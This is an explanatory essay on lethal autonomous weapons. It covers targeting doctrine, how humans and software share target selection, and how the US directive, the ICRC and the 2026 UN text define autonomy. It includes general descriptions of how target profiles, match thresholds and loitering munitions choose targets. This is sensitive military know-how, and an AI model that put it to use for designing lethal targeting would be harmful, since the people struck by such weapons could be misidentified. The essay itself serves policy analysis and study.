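# Human Trigger Presses and Weapon Autonomy: Shared Human and Machine Decisions in Targeting

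## How targets are chosen, and where people and machines take part

Armed forces use software at many points in finding and attacking targets. Software in headquarters sorts intelligence, and software inside some weapons compares what a camera or radar picks up with stored descriptions of enemy equipment. In many such systems a person still performs the trigger press, the last physical act that releases force or lets a machine release it. Some people hold that a weapon that waits for a human to fire lacks autonomy, while others hold that the machine exercises autonomy of its own in the part of the decision it performs, whoever presses the trigger.

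A drone might fly over open country while its software scans the camera video, picks out the vehicles and marks some of them as mobile rocket launchers. The marked vehicles appear on a remote operator's screen. The operator looks at them and presses a button, and the drone fires a missile at one of them.

The operator, the software and other people all played a part in choosing the target. The operator fired and could have declined to, but looked only at vehicles the software had marked and gave no thought to the others. Other people had already decided that rocket launchers were worth attacking, and somebody had built the description the software uses to tell a launcher from a lorry.

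### Selection as repeated narrowing

Selecting a target means choosing it over alternatives by some criterion. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study in international law, argues that armed forces do this many times before an attack, starting with a large pool of candidates and applying one filter after another. Political criteria determine which kinds of target may enter the pool. Operational criteria favour the objects that matter most to the enemy's ability to fight, intelligence criteria concern whether staff know enough about an object to proceed, and legal criteria apply throughout.

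The argument relies on the 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting. The doctrine describes how NATO intends to work and excludes close combat and self-defence, so it is not a guide to every shot fired in a war. Ekelhof (2018) reached much the same view in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* after attending targeting courses and exercises and talking to more than fifty military practitioners. Both describe targeting as a process rather than an action, with selection beginning before anyone has assigned a weapon. Ekelhof also estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the work. If that is even close to right, software that sorts intelligence can influence the choice of targets long before anyone fires.

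### Deliberate targeting

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know about, and it begins with guidance. The North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, approves broad target sets, and the force commander turns political aims into military objectives. The commander's guidance also covers what belongs on the no-strike list of protected places and objects. People do this work, and the automation that Sari describes begins at the next stage.

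In target development, staff look for objects of interest and build a file on each, which at first covers its identity, location, function, significance and description. Programs already detect, classify and track objects in drone video and satellite images, which is the job of the US Department of Defense's Project Maven. Other programs match a candidate's physical or electronic signature with the features of a known class of military equipment. Intelligence staff then check the accuracy of the file. Sari thinks this check is harder to automate, because nobody has managed to formalise well how to judge whether a source is credible. Software can still help by testing whether separate sources agree, for instance by checking whether a suspect telephone is at the address in the file.

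The next step is validation. A board under the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, decides whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go onto a list of valid targets, some with restrictions. Software may have supplied and cross-checked much of the evidence, but the board makes the legal judgement.

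Planners next work out which weapon or other means would suit each target and estimate the harm to civilians. They then rank the targets by priority, and some forces reportedly use AI tools for this. The commander approves the final list, which under NATO doctrine is a formal order to engage.

The people carrying out the attack make the last check. They must obtain positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is a valid military objective. This connects the file that the board validated, perhaps weeks earlier, to an actual vehicle or building. Operators may use their eyes, electronic sensors, or systems that tell friend from foe, so a machine can do much of the recognition.

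Unaided humans make many mistakes at this point, and those mistakes kill people. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those errors. Work, who defends a cautious use of autonomy in weapons, takes this as a reason to expect that better recognition software would save lives, at least in fields such as air defence. These figures alone do not show how a machine would have performed in the same situations.

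Sari finds that, as of 2026, computer tools are in use at every stage from discovery to execution, but no system runs the whole chain. A weapon in flight has too little computing power and too limited a connection to wider intelligence to do so.

### The faster sequence

A rocket launcher that fires and drives away will not wait for a board. For targets that turn up late or unexpectedly, forces use dynamic targeting, which applies the same kinds of criteria in a compressed form. NATO breaks it into find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The US equivalent, *JP 3-60* (2018), has the same five steps from find to engage. Here is the sequence beside the drone case:

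| Step | What doctrine asks for | What happens in the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible target and decide whether it deserves attention | Software scans the video and marks likely launchers |
| Fix | Identify and locate it, make a first assessment of risk, work out how much time there is | Software classifies the vehicle and computes its position |
| Track | Follow it without a break, keep the identification current, watch for civilians | Software holds the mark on the moving vehicle |
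| Target | Check the restrictions and the expected civilian harm; give final approval | The operator, or a commander behind the operator, approves |
| Engage | Attack, and monitor the attack | The operator presses the button; the missile steers itself |
| Exploit and assess | Use any opening the attack creates; find out what it did | Software scans the area again; staff judge the result |

Doctrine puts several checks in the target step, and a commander with what NATO calls target engagement authority must approve the attack before anyone carries it out. In the drone case, one trigger press can both approve the attack and fire the weapon. In that case, someone may have made the checks earlier, for launchers in general, the operator may make them while looking at the screen, or nobody may make them.

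Some existing software prepares the decision in this way. According to Charter 97's *The US Creates Program Allowing To Aim Drones At Target* (2025), a news item relaying the trade press, a US Army software unit built a program called Shrike that recognises a target and drafts the request to open fire. The program reportedly cut the response time from fifteen minutes to one. The news item is thin evidence for the exact figures, but it is clear enough that the person comes in at the end, to approve or reject the request.

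When a fight moves too fast even for this, troops use what the doctrine calls combat engagement: those on the spot decide whether to attack, without a separate targeting process for that particular shot.

### Target profiles and sensor matching

The software in the drone compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored set of features, rather than seeing a rocket launcher as a soldier does. In rough outline, it takes an image or a radio signal from the sensor, separates objects from the background, measures each object's features, and computes how closely they fit the profile. If the fit reaches a threshold that people set in advance, the software treats the object as a match. A higher threshold makes it mark fewer lorries as launchers but miss more real launchers.

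According to Work, US weapons that search for their own targets use the same arrangement. Their algorithms compare a possible target with a library of approved targets, and the weapon does not attack if there is no match.

How reliable a match is depends on the features being compared. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area while it searches. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of signatures from hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a radar that matches, breaking off if the radar goes silent. The signature it detects is also what makes the object a hostile radar. The SPICE-250, a guided munition with a camera, learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then compares its camera images with that appearance. Appearance is only indirect evidence of what an object is, and the match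 is only as reliable as that evidence. For example, a lorry carrying long pipes looks somewhat like a rocket launcher.

Sari counts five uses of the word "identify" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons: detecting that an object is there, confirming that it is the one target somebody picked beforehand, matching it to a profile, writing the profile, and judging that the law permits an attack on it. The drone's software does the detecting and the matching, and people wrote the profile. Nobody picked a particular vehicle in advance, and the legal judgement so far concerns only the class of target. As Sari points out, establishing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

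### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and officials commonly describe the human role with three phrases, which picture the attack as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting.

A person is *in the loop* when the system performs a task and then waits for that person to act before continuing. The drone operator is in the loop at the moment of firing.

A person is *on the loop* when the system can sense, decide and act by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Work's examples are the automatic modes of two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Designers added these modes for mass air and missile raids that would overwhelm human operators, and crews can take back control.

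A person is *out of the loop* when the system, once activated, completes the attack with no further human input. The CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine of 1979, lay anchored to the sea floor and listened for submarines. It was designed to release a torpedo when it detected a hostile one, with nobody watching. People still controlled a good deal by choosing where to lay it and designing it to ignore surface ships. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), classes such measures as forms of human control. They include limits on the type of target, the area and the duration, and control over who else may be there. The study's remaining concern is that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it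 will strike, or when, or where.

The phrases describe a person's role in a particular task, so the task needs to be named. An ordinary homing missile also flies its last stretch without human input, but a person chose the ship or aircraft it is chasing. The drone operator is in the loop for firing, but may be out of the loop for sorting vehicles into launchers and non-launchers if the software does this without pausing for the operator's input.

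### Decision-support systems, weapons, and the link between them

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but applies no force itself. A weapon is made to injure people or damage objects. Sari distinguishes the two by physical effect. A decision-support system produces assessments and recommendations, and at least one human decision comes between these and any use of force. The distinction has legal consequences, because a program that only advises is not a weapon and so is not covered by the rules that govern weapons. Other definitions are looser. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes decision-support systems as software that can "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information", which could cover more than advice.

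A weapon *system*, however, includes more than the part that explodes. It also includes the sensors, computers, controls and communication links that the weapon directly needs in order to work. By that definition, the drone's recognition software could be classed as decision support or as part of the weapon system. To the operator it looks like decision support, since it proposes a target and waits for a response. But it is physically part of the machine that carries the missile, and the missile may depend on it to find the vehicle. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates three military jobs that people often treat as one: processing intelligence, nominating targets, and "last mile targeting", in which a weapon with little autonomy, or one that has lost its link to the operator, finishes the attack by itself. A single drone could make use of all three.

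Existing technology can link a headquarters program to a drone. The program sifts intelligence and proposes an area to search. People approve the area and the class of target, and load the target profile. The drone scans the area, ranks what matches the profile, and sends the best match to a screen with a button beside it. Companies already sell software to connect such systems. Sari cites the American firm Anduril's description of its Lattice software as a platform that joins thousands of sensors and "effectors" (weapons and other devices that act on a target). Lattice does not carry out strikes itself.

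In a chain like this one, people set the terms at the start and one person acts at the end, but how much that last person decides varies. Sari notes that in some arrangements the machine's output informs a decision that is still open, while in others the operator only confirms it. An operator with time, a second camera and a telephone line to the intelligence staff can ask why the software marked this vehicle and look at the ones it left out. With a single image and a few seconds, the operator can do little more than choose whether to press the button.

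The hardware also doesn't determine the person's role. The manufacturer of the SPICE-250 told reporters that whether the weapon may attack another target when it cannot find its assigned one depends on the user's policy and rules of engagement. Similarly, a change of settings could let the drone release its missile at any match above the threshold without waiting for a person to press the trigger, while the scanning and matching stayed the same.

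## What it means to call a weapon autonomous

A drone that waits for its operator before firing and a drone that fires by itself may differ by one setting. Whether only the second is autonomous depends on what "autonomous" means. At least four meanings are in use, so people can agree on every fact about how a weapon works and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

### Four senses of autonomy

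In moral philosophy, autonomy is self-government. Immanuel Kant thought people were autonomous because they can act on principles they recognise as binding, instead of following whichever desire is strongest. Many philosophers tie moral responsibility to this capacity. No official definition of an autonomous weapon requires it, and no weapon in service has it.

The British government once set a test that was nearly as strict. In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system, if told to stop the shelling of a town, would work out for itself whether to attack the launchers, cut off their ammunition or wait. The ministry called machines that follow preset rules "automated". Sari reports that British diplomats made a similar argument at the UN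 talks in 2018. They said that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, detects targets by parameters that people have set but does not select them by its own reasoning. Yet the Phalanx counts as autonomous under most other definitions, because it searches, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement.

Engineers often call a machine autonomous in the more modest sense that it operates for some time without outside control. A survey drone that loses its radio link and flies home is autonomous in this sense. The measure is how long the machine runs alone, which is a poor guide to whether a person or the machine chose the target. A drone that maps a forest for ten hours scores higher than a missile that picks its own target in the last ten seconds of flight.

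In the fourth sense, a machine is autonomous in a particular function, such as navigation or target selection, if it performs that function without human intervention. The ICRC brought this approach into the UN talks in 2014 when it proposed focusing on the critical functions, those that matter most for the use of force. Sari quotes a 2018 Swiss statement that takes the same view: "What matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously."

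In the functional sense, a weapon can be autonomous in one function and not in another, so whether it is autonomous can only be answered for a particular function. The drone that marks rocket launchers for its operator is autonomous in sorting vehicles, probably autonomous in keeping itself in the air, and not autonomous in firing. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

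Most official definitions now use the functional sense, but they differ over which functions count and how many of them the machine must perform. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared the definitions of states and international organisations and found that they emphasise different things. They identified four aspects that a definition should cover: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. Under their own proposal, a weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention, even when a person is in the loop. The drone would therefore be an autonomous weapon whoever pressed the trigger, though governments have mostly defined the term differently.

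### The American definitions

The best-known official definitions are American. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 directive of the same number. Under the 2023 version, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version read "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion, but it changes little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

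An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is a subtype that lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems fit this description. A weapon can therefore be autonomous even if a human can veto its attacks. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead under a veto but not under a requirement of consent.

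A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive allows machines to perform other functions, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking selected targets, homing in on them, and "timing of when to fire", as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

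The inclusion of timing shows that the American categories depend on who selects the target, not on who fires. A gun is semi-autonomous if a person chooses the aircraft and the gun then chooses when to shoot. If the gun chooses the aircraft itself, it is autonomous, even with an officer sitting beside it ready to press the stop button.

The directive defines target selection only as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". But a semi-autonomous weapon may identify *potential* targets by itself. So the drone's software could narrow a hundred vehicles to one, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous as long as the operator controls the decision to attack that one. The glossary doesn't specify how much an operator must know or consider to have such control. Elsewhere, the directive does require an interface that trained operators can readily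 understand, so that they can make informed decisions.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If the operator chooses only the model and the weapon finds the tanks, the weapon is autonomous. Just Security describes a case where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, which would be very close to searching for a model of tank.

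Another difficulty is that the directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The directive partly addresses this overlap by considering a weapon's modes of operation. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes goes through the procedure for autonomous weapons, and a weapon avoids that procedure only if none of its modes is intended for autonomous use.

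If a weapon is classed as autonomous, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised autonomous weapons, chiefly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attack and that fire at equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not apply to the CAPTOR mine, which released its torpedo without human supervision.

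American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, as Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (2025). The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They might exercise that judgement when they decide where and against what to launch a weapon that will then pick its own targets. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That may describe the practice, but the directive sets out how such weapons can be approved and does not ban them.

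### The Red Cross definitions

The ICRC has changed its wording several times, and the changes anticipate the later dispute among governments. In 2014 it listed four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In 2015 it combined most of them, so that "selecting" a target meant searching for or detecting it, identifying it, tracking it and selecting it. In 2025, Sari reports, it proposed to the UN group that identification should again be listed separately. Its own 2026 definition is still short, however, and covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention.

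This is close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon, and both are broad. *Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Clarification* (Wood, 2023) argues that they are much broader than many writers recognise, and that writers who do not state their definition often argue past one another. Both definitions cover the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking munition from the early 1990s. Anyone who uses either definition and argues that autonomous weapons are a future danger therefore needs to explain what is new. It may be the range of targets or the places where armed forces use the weapons, but it can't be just the ability to select and engage targets.

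### The United Nations text of June 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of governmental experts has been working on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as the talks go on. The preamble to the 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that no part of the draft has reached consensus until all of it has.

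The version of 5 June 2026, quoted by Sari, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated" technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target ..." who operates it. The phrase about components covers weapons whose functions are spread over several machines, such as software on the ground and a missile on a drone.

Sub-paragraph 1A adds two clarifications. The first deals with work that people do in advance. A system does not cease to be autonomous because a human designed it, programmed it or determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Without this sentence, the maker of almost any such weapon could reply that people had written the target profile, so the machine did not really identify anything alone. (Whether a programmed machine can have autonomy of its own is a separate objection, and the sentence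 does not try to answer it.)

The second clarification excludes a system when the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This sentence used the verb "chooses" when delegates first saw it on 5 March 2026.

Suppose an officer loads the profile of a rocket launcher into a drone and sends it to search a valley and attack anything that matches. The officer has determined a set of potential targets, and the drone remains an autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends it to destroy the launcher beside the bridge, the second sentence applies and the drone no longer counts as autonomous. The case is harder to classify when an operator presses a button beside a marked vehicle. The software found the vehicle, but a person carrying out the attack approved it, and one could say that this person determined the target. The text contains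 no test of how much a person must do to determine a target.

### "And" or "or"

The governments have also argued for years about whether "and" or "or" should join the functions. Fewer weapons qualify as autonomous if they must identify, select *and* engage targets without human intervention than if any one of these functions is enough. Most of the versions below come from Sari's history of the drafts. The July 2024 wording comes from *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), a submission by the British campaign group Article 36.

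| Date | Functions named | What the machine must do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, agreed conclusion | "identification, selection or engagement" | Any one of them |
| 26 July 2024 | "select and engage" | Both |
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support these tasks | All three, or help with them |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Engage, plus at least one of the others |
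| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | Both, with identification as part of selection |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | All three |
| 5 June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | All three, unless people determined the specific target |

Governments' positions have been less consistent than the table suggests. Draft articles that the United States and its partners submitted in 2023 use "and" in the preamble but "or" in article 2. In 2025, delegations that wanted "and" cited the 2019 conclusion in support, although it uses "or".

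Here is roughly how three of the wordings sort four kinds of system, if one takes the words at face value and leaves sub-paragraph 1A aside:

| System | "Identify, select or engage" | "Identify and/or select, and engage" | "Identify, select and engage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters program that recommends targets | In, if it counts as part of a weapon system | Out | Out |
| Drone that marks launchers for an operator who fires | In | Out, if the press counts as human intervention | Out, if the press counts as human intervention |
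| Missile that homes in on a ship an officer chose | In | Disputed: it may "identify" the ship by recognising it | Out, if the officer did the selecting |
| Harpy searching an area for radars | In | In | In |

Governments that want a broad wording fear loopholes. If the definition joins the functions with "and", a state could keep a weapon outside the rules by pointing to human involvement in only one of them. If selection means final approval, it could be enough for a person to approve every target the machine proposes without really assessing any of them, even though the machine would do everything of substance. The fear is reasonable because such an arrangement would be easy to set up and hard for an inspector to detect.

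On the other side, governments fear that a broad wording would ban or regulate weapons that armed forces have used lawfully for decades. The usual example is the homing missile, which chases a ship or aircraft that a person chose. If a weapon is autonomous when it selects or engages targets by itself, the homing missile qualifies because it engages by itself. Some delegations worried that even the draft of December 2025, which used "and" instead of "or", might still cover fire-and-forget missiles. The sentence added in March 2026 was a response to that worry.

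Both sides have a point, but the choice of conjunction could not settle the matter because the words it joined had no fixed meaning. In the talks, "identify" could mean anything from detecting that an object exists to judging that the law permits an attack on it. A missile "identifies" a ship in one of these senses but not in others. The chair removed the verb in May 2025 on the grounds that "select" already included it. Many delegations welcomed the shorter formula as less restrictive, but others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting and that merging them would blur the boundary between autonomous weapons and other weapons. In September 2025 the group discussed defining identification as scanning an environment and matching what is there to a predetermined profile. The verb returned in December without that definition.

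### Sari's alternative

Sari proposes to stop arguing about the connector and return to the shorter formula of weapons that select and engage. Selection would include identification and the other steps that narrow many candidates to one target. The substantive question would then be which of those steps people perform before they activate the weapon and which they leave to the weapon.

One argument for this is that the hybrid wording of November 2024 adds little. It was meant to cover two arrangements besides the one in which the machine performs every function. In the first, the machine identifies and engages targets, but humans make every selection. Sub-paragraph 1A now excludes this arrangement because humans have determined the targets. In the second, humans identify all the targets and the machine selects among them. This is hard to imagine in practice, because officers would have to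 enter each identification into the machine and wait for its decision. If the machine only applied preset rules to vehicles that people had already identified one by one, it would in effect be attacking targets that people had picked.

Sari also points out that some work fits neither verb. Checking the quality of intelligence does not produce a new target or choose between targets. Setting the threshold at which software accepts a match is a choice, but it concerns how later identification will work. A definition with three verbs leaves out this work, even though the work can affect which vehicle the missile hits.

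This is a better way to describe weapons, because it makes people state what the operator did and what the software did, and it allows for the fact that humans do some of the selecting in a typical autonomous weapon. It is less obviously a better way to regulate them. A treaty or an approval procedure has to separate the weapons it covers from those it doesn't, and a list of who did what doesn't do that. Sari argues that the inclusive reading meets the concern about nominal human involvement, because a system that finds and proposes targets is already performing part of selection. But the definition would still contain the phrase "without intervention by a human", and a state could still claim that pressing the button is an intervention, so somebody would have to decide what counts as one.

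### Where the texts stood in December 2026

The June draft was soon replaced. The experts met again at the end of August, and a United Nations (2026) transcript records their chair telling delegates that they had adopted their final report by consensus on Friday 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) counted 128 countries and dated the agreement to Saturday, perhaps because the meeting had "stopped the clock" on Friday evening to finish its work. The new characterisation is in paragraph 25 of the final report.

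The argument over which connector to use seems to have ended with "and". In the United Nations transcript of the session, Nigeria's delegate supported the paragraph and described it as concerned with the capacity to "identify, select, and engage" targets. Delegates instead argued over other small words, such as "can", which the United Kingdom wanted to keep.

Before the adoption, the chair read out several understandings, which are recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter, and the group had rejected proposals to include them. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people involved in the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets within which the system finds its own objects does not count as a specific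 group, and a system that uses one still falls within the characterisation.

The UN and American definitions now treat groups of targets in almost the same way, and both use a formation as an example, but they differ on capability. A drone that can find and attack launchers without an operator, but which its owner intends to use only with an operator's approval, could be semi-autonomous under the American definition and still have the capability that the UN text describes. It is not entirely clear how the UN text's emphasis on capability fits with its exclusion for specific targets, because the exclusion depends on what people do in a given attack. The same drone might fall outside the UN definition when an officer picks the launcher and inside it the next day when the drone searches for one.

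Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph was descriptive and created no new legal obligations. The delegate added that references to human control should not be taken to require constant, direct control over a weapon.

The report went to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. These weapons therefore have an agreed working description, but no rule yet depends on it.

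American policy was under review at the same time. In June 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported a presidential order to speed up military use of AI. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until around early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to have come out by early December, which leaves the 2023 definitions as the latest public ones. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued planning for the weapons themselves. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

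A bill in the U.S. Congress has a general clause that defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. Read on its own, the clause would cover many weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, including a drone whose operator presses the button.

The definitions also figured in a commercial dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed over issues including Claude's use in "fully autonomous weapons". The directive has no such category. The phrase might cover only weapons that nobody supervises, or also those that an operator can stop. It is also unclear how the phrase would apply to a model that ranks targets or proposes plans from a headquarters and leaves the firing to people. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out military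 tasks in several steps would fall under the present definitions, which were written for weapon systems.

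## What pressing the trigger decides

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon require that no human intervenes in the attack, and pressing a trigger looks like the plainest intervention there is. Together these points make a short argument:

1. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention.
2. A trigger press is a human intervention.
3. So a weapon that a person fires is not autonomous.

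The conclusion is reassuring. When the first American directive on autonomy in weapons came out in 2012, *Wired* assured readers in a headline that "a human will always decide when a robot kills you". Gubrud (2015), an early critic of the directive, quotes it as an example of how widely people misread the directive, which lets officials approve weapons that fire without anyone's consent. But the argument does not depend on that misreading, and it has more merit than its critics usually acknowledge.

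### The case for the press

A targeting mistake harms no one until someone presses the trigger. If the software has marked a school bus as a rocket launcher, the operator can still prevent the harm by refusing to fire. For a bullet or an unguided bomb, the press is the last point at which anyone can withhold force.

A trigger press is also easy to check, whereas even the operator may find it hard to say whether they exercised good judgement. The system can store the time of the press along with the picture that was on the screen. Gubrud has little faith in the official categories, but he still relies on this property. His proposed treaty would require a human operator to take deliberate action before each engagement, and an encrypted record of the decision and its data would let others verify it.

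And the press identifies a person who acted, so an investigator knows whom to question first.

When a definition joins the functions with "and", a human who intervenes only in the engagement still takes the weapon out of the category, no matter how much of the searching and sorting the machine did.

All this is true of the act of pressing the trigger, however much or little the press decides. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes fighter pilots on missions for which planners have already picked the targets and loaded the coordinates. The pilots check that the weapons have the right coordinates and seem to be working, then drop the bombs. An Italian general who used to be a fighter pilot told Saxon that the chain of command and the officer who approved the mission are responsible for making sure the target is correct. People in an office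 chose the target, and that is why such an attack is not autonomous. The pilot's press released the bomb but decided very little about what it would hit.

So the second premise needs a closer look. To understand any trigger press, we need to know what had not yet been decided when the person made it.

### Four jobs for one button

A person may press the trigger to strike a target they found, to approve a target the machine found, to start a search in which the machine will find targets later, or to consent in advance and let the machine choose when to fire. The table applies these distinctions to particular weapons and adds the mine, which nobody fires at the time of the attack. The last column uses the UN characterisation as adopted in September 2026, with the understandings that the chair read out.

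| Weapon | What the person fixed | What the machine fixed | American directive | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rifle | The target and the moment | Nothing | Not covered | Out |
| Homing missile fired at a known radar | Which radar | The steering | Semi-autonomous | Out: a person determined the target |
| Sentry gun that waits for approval | Where it watches; whether it fires | Which figure it proposes; the aim | Semi-autonomous, if approving counts as selecting | Out, if approving counts as intervening or as determining the target |
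| Harpy | The area, the class of radar, the launch | Which radar, and when | Autonomous | In |
| Rifle sight that times the shot | The target, and consent to fire | The instant of firing | Semi-autonomous, if covered | Out: a person determined the target |
| Simple mine | The place and the sensitivity | Nothing beyond reacting when something sets it off | Not covered | Unclear |

### Firing at a target the person found

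A soldier with an ordinary rifle sees someone, decides to shoot and shoots. A human performs every function, and the trigger argument is correct here. The American directive doesn't apply, because it excludes unguided munitions.

Homing weapons are less simple because they steer themselves after the press. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War was one of the first. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes how the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew found a ship before firing at it, and the microphones corrected their aim.

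Some modern missiles lock on to the target before launch, so the pilot knows which aircraft the missile is following. Others lock on after launch. A missile of this kind leaves with no data on the particular aircraft, flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker (the sensor in its nose) and homes in on whatever meets its parameters. The pilot controls the outcome by choosing the time and direction of the shot, so that only the intended aircraft should be in view when the seeker comes on.

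The Department of Defense accepts this as human selection. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews use tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The rule is sensible, but it makes human selection a matter of probability. If an airliner strays into the seeker's view, the missile may hit it. The department would call that an unintended engagement, and the missile would still count as semi-autonomous.

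The trigger argument's conclusion is correct for all these weapons under the official definitions, but this is because somebody had chosen a particular ship or aircraft before firing, not because somebody pressed the trigger. The same press without that earlier choice gives a different result.

### Launching a search

The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both destroy radars by homing in on their signals, and a person launches both. Scharre and Horowitz compare their flight times. A HARM has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes. It cannot search a wide area, and a crew that fires it without a specific radar in mind will probably waste it. A Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for a radar.

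The people who launch a Harpy choose the area, the classes of radar in its library and the time of launch. They need not know of any particular radar. It's possible that no radar is switched on when the weapon takes off, and the one it destroys may belong to a unit that arrives an hour later. Saxon concludes that the last human decision is the decision to launch, "rather than a targeting judgment". Scharre and Horowitz likewise class the Harpy among the few existing weapons that choose specific targets with no human in or on the loop.

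The Harpy is enough to defeat the general claim, because a person launches it and it is still an autonomous weapon under the American definition and the UN characterisation. The American definition allows for a human launch, since it covers weapons that select and engage targets "once activated" and without "further" intervention. The UN draft of June 2026 lacked the word "further" and referred only to acting without intervention by a human operating the system. But a launch can't count as an intervention in that sense, because a person launches or switches on every weapon. No weapon would then qualify, and the governments that spent a decade on the characterisation must have meant it to cover some.

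There are two ways to resist the example. One is to dispute the facts. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, told Saxon by email in 2015 that "there is always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, and that current systems have no loitering mode. Saxon sets this against the company's own publicity, which described a weapon that loiters for many hours and attacks radars autonomously. It is possible that the company had changed the product, or that it was thinking of a later model. The publicity agrees with most other accounts of the Harpy, but the argument doesn't hang on one weapon. Between them, Scharre and Horowitz and Just Security supply others:

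- The United States had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s that searched for ships in a similar way.
- In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved, according to Ukrainian intelligence.
- At least thirty countries have or are developing air defences that, once a crew has switched on the automatic mode, fire at incoming missiles without a positive human decision about each one.

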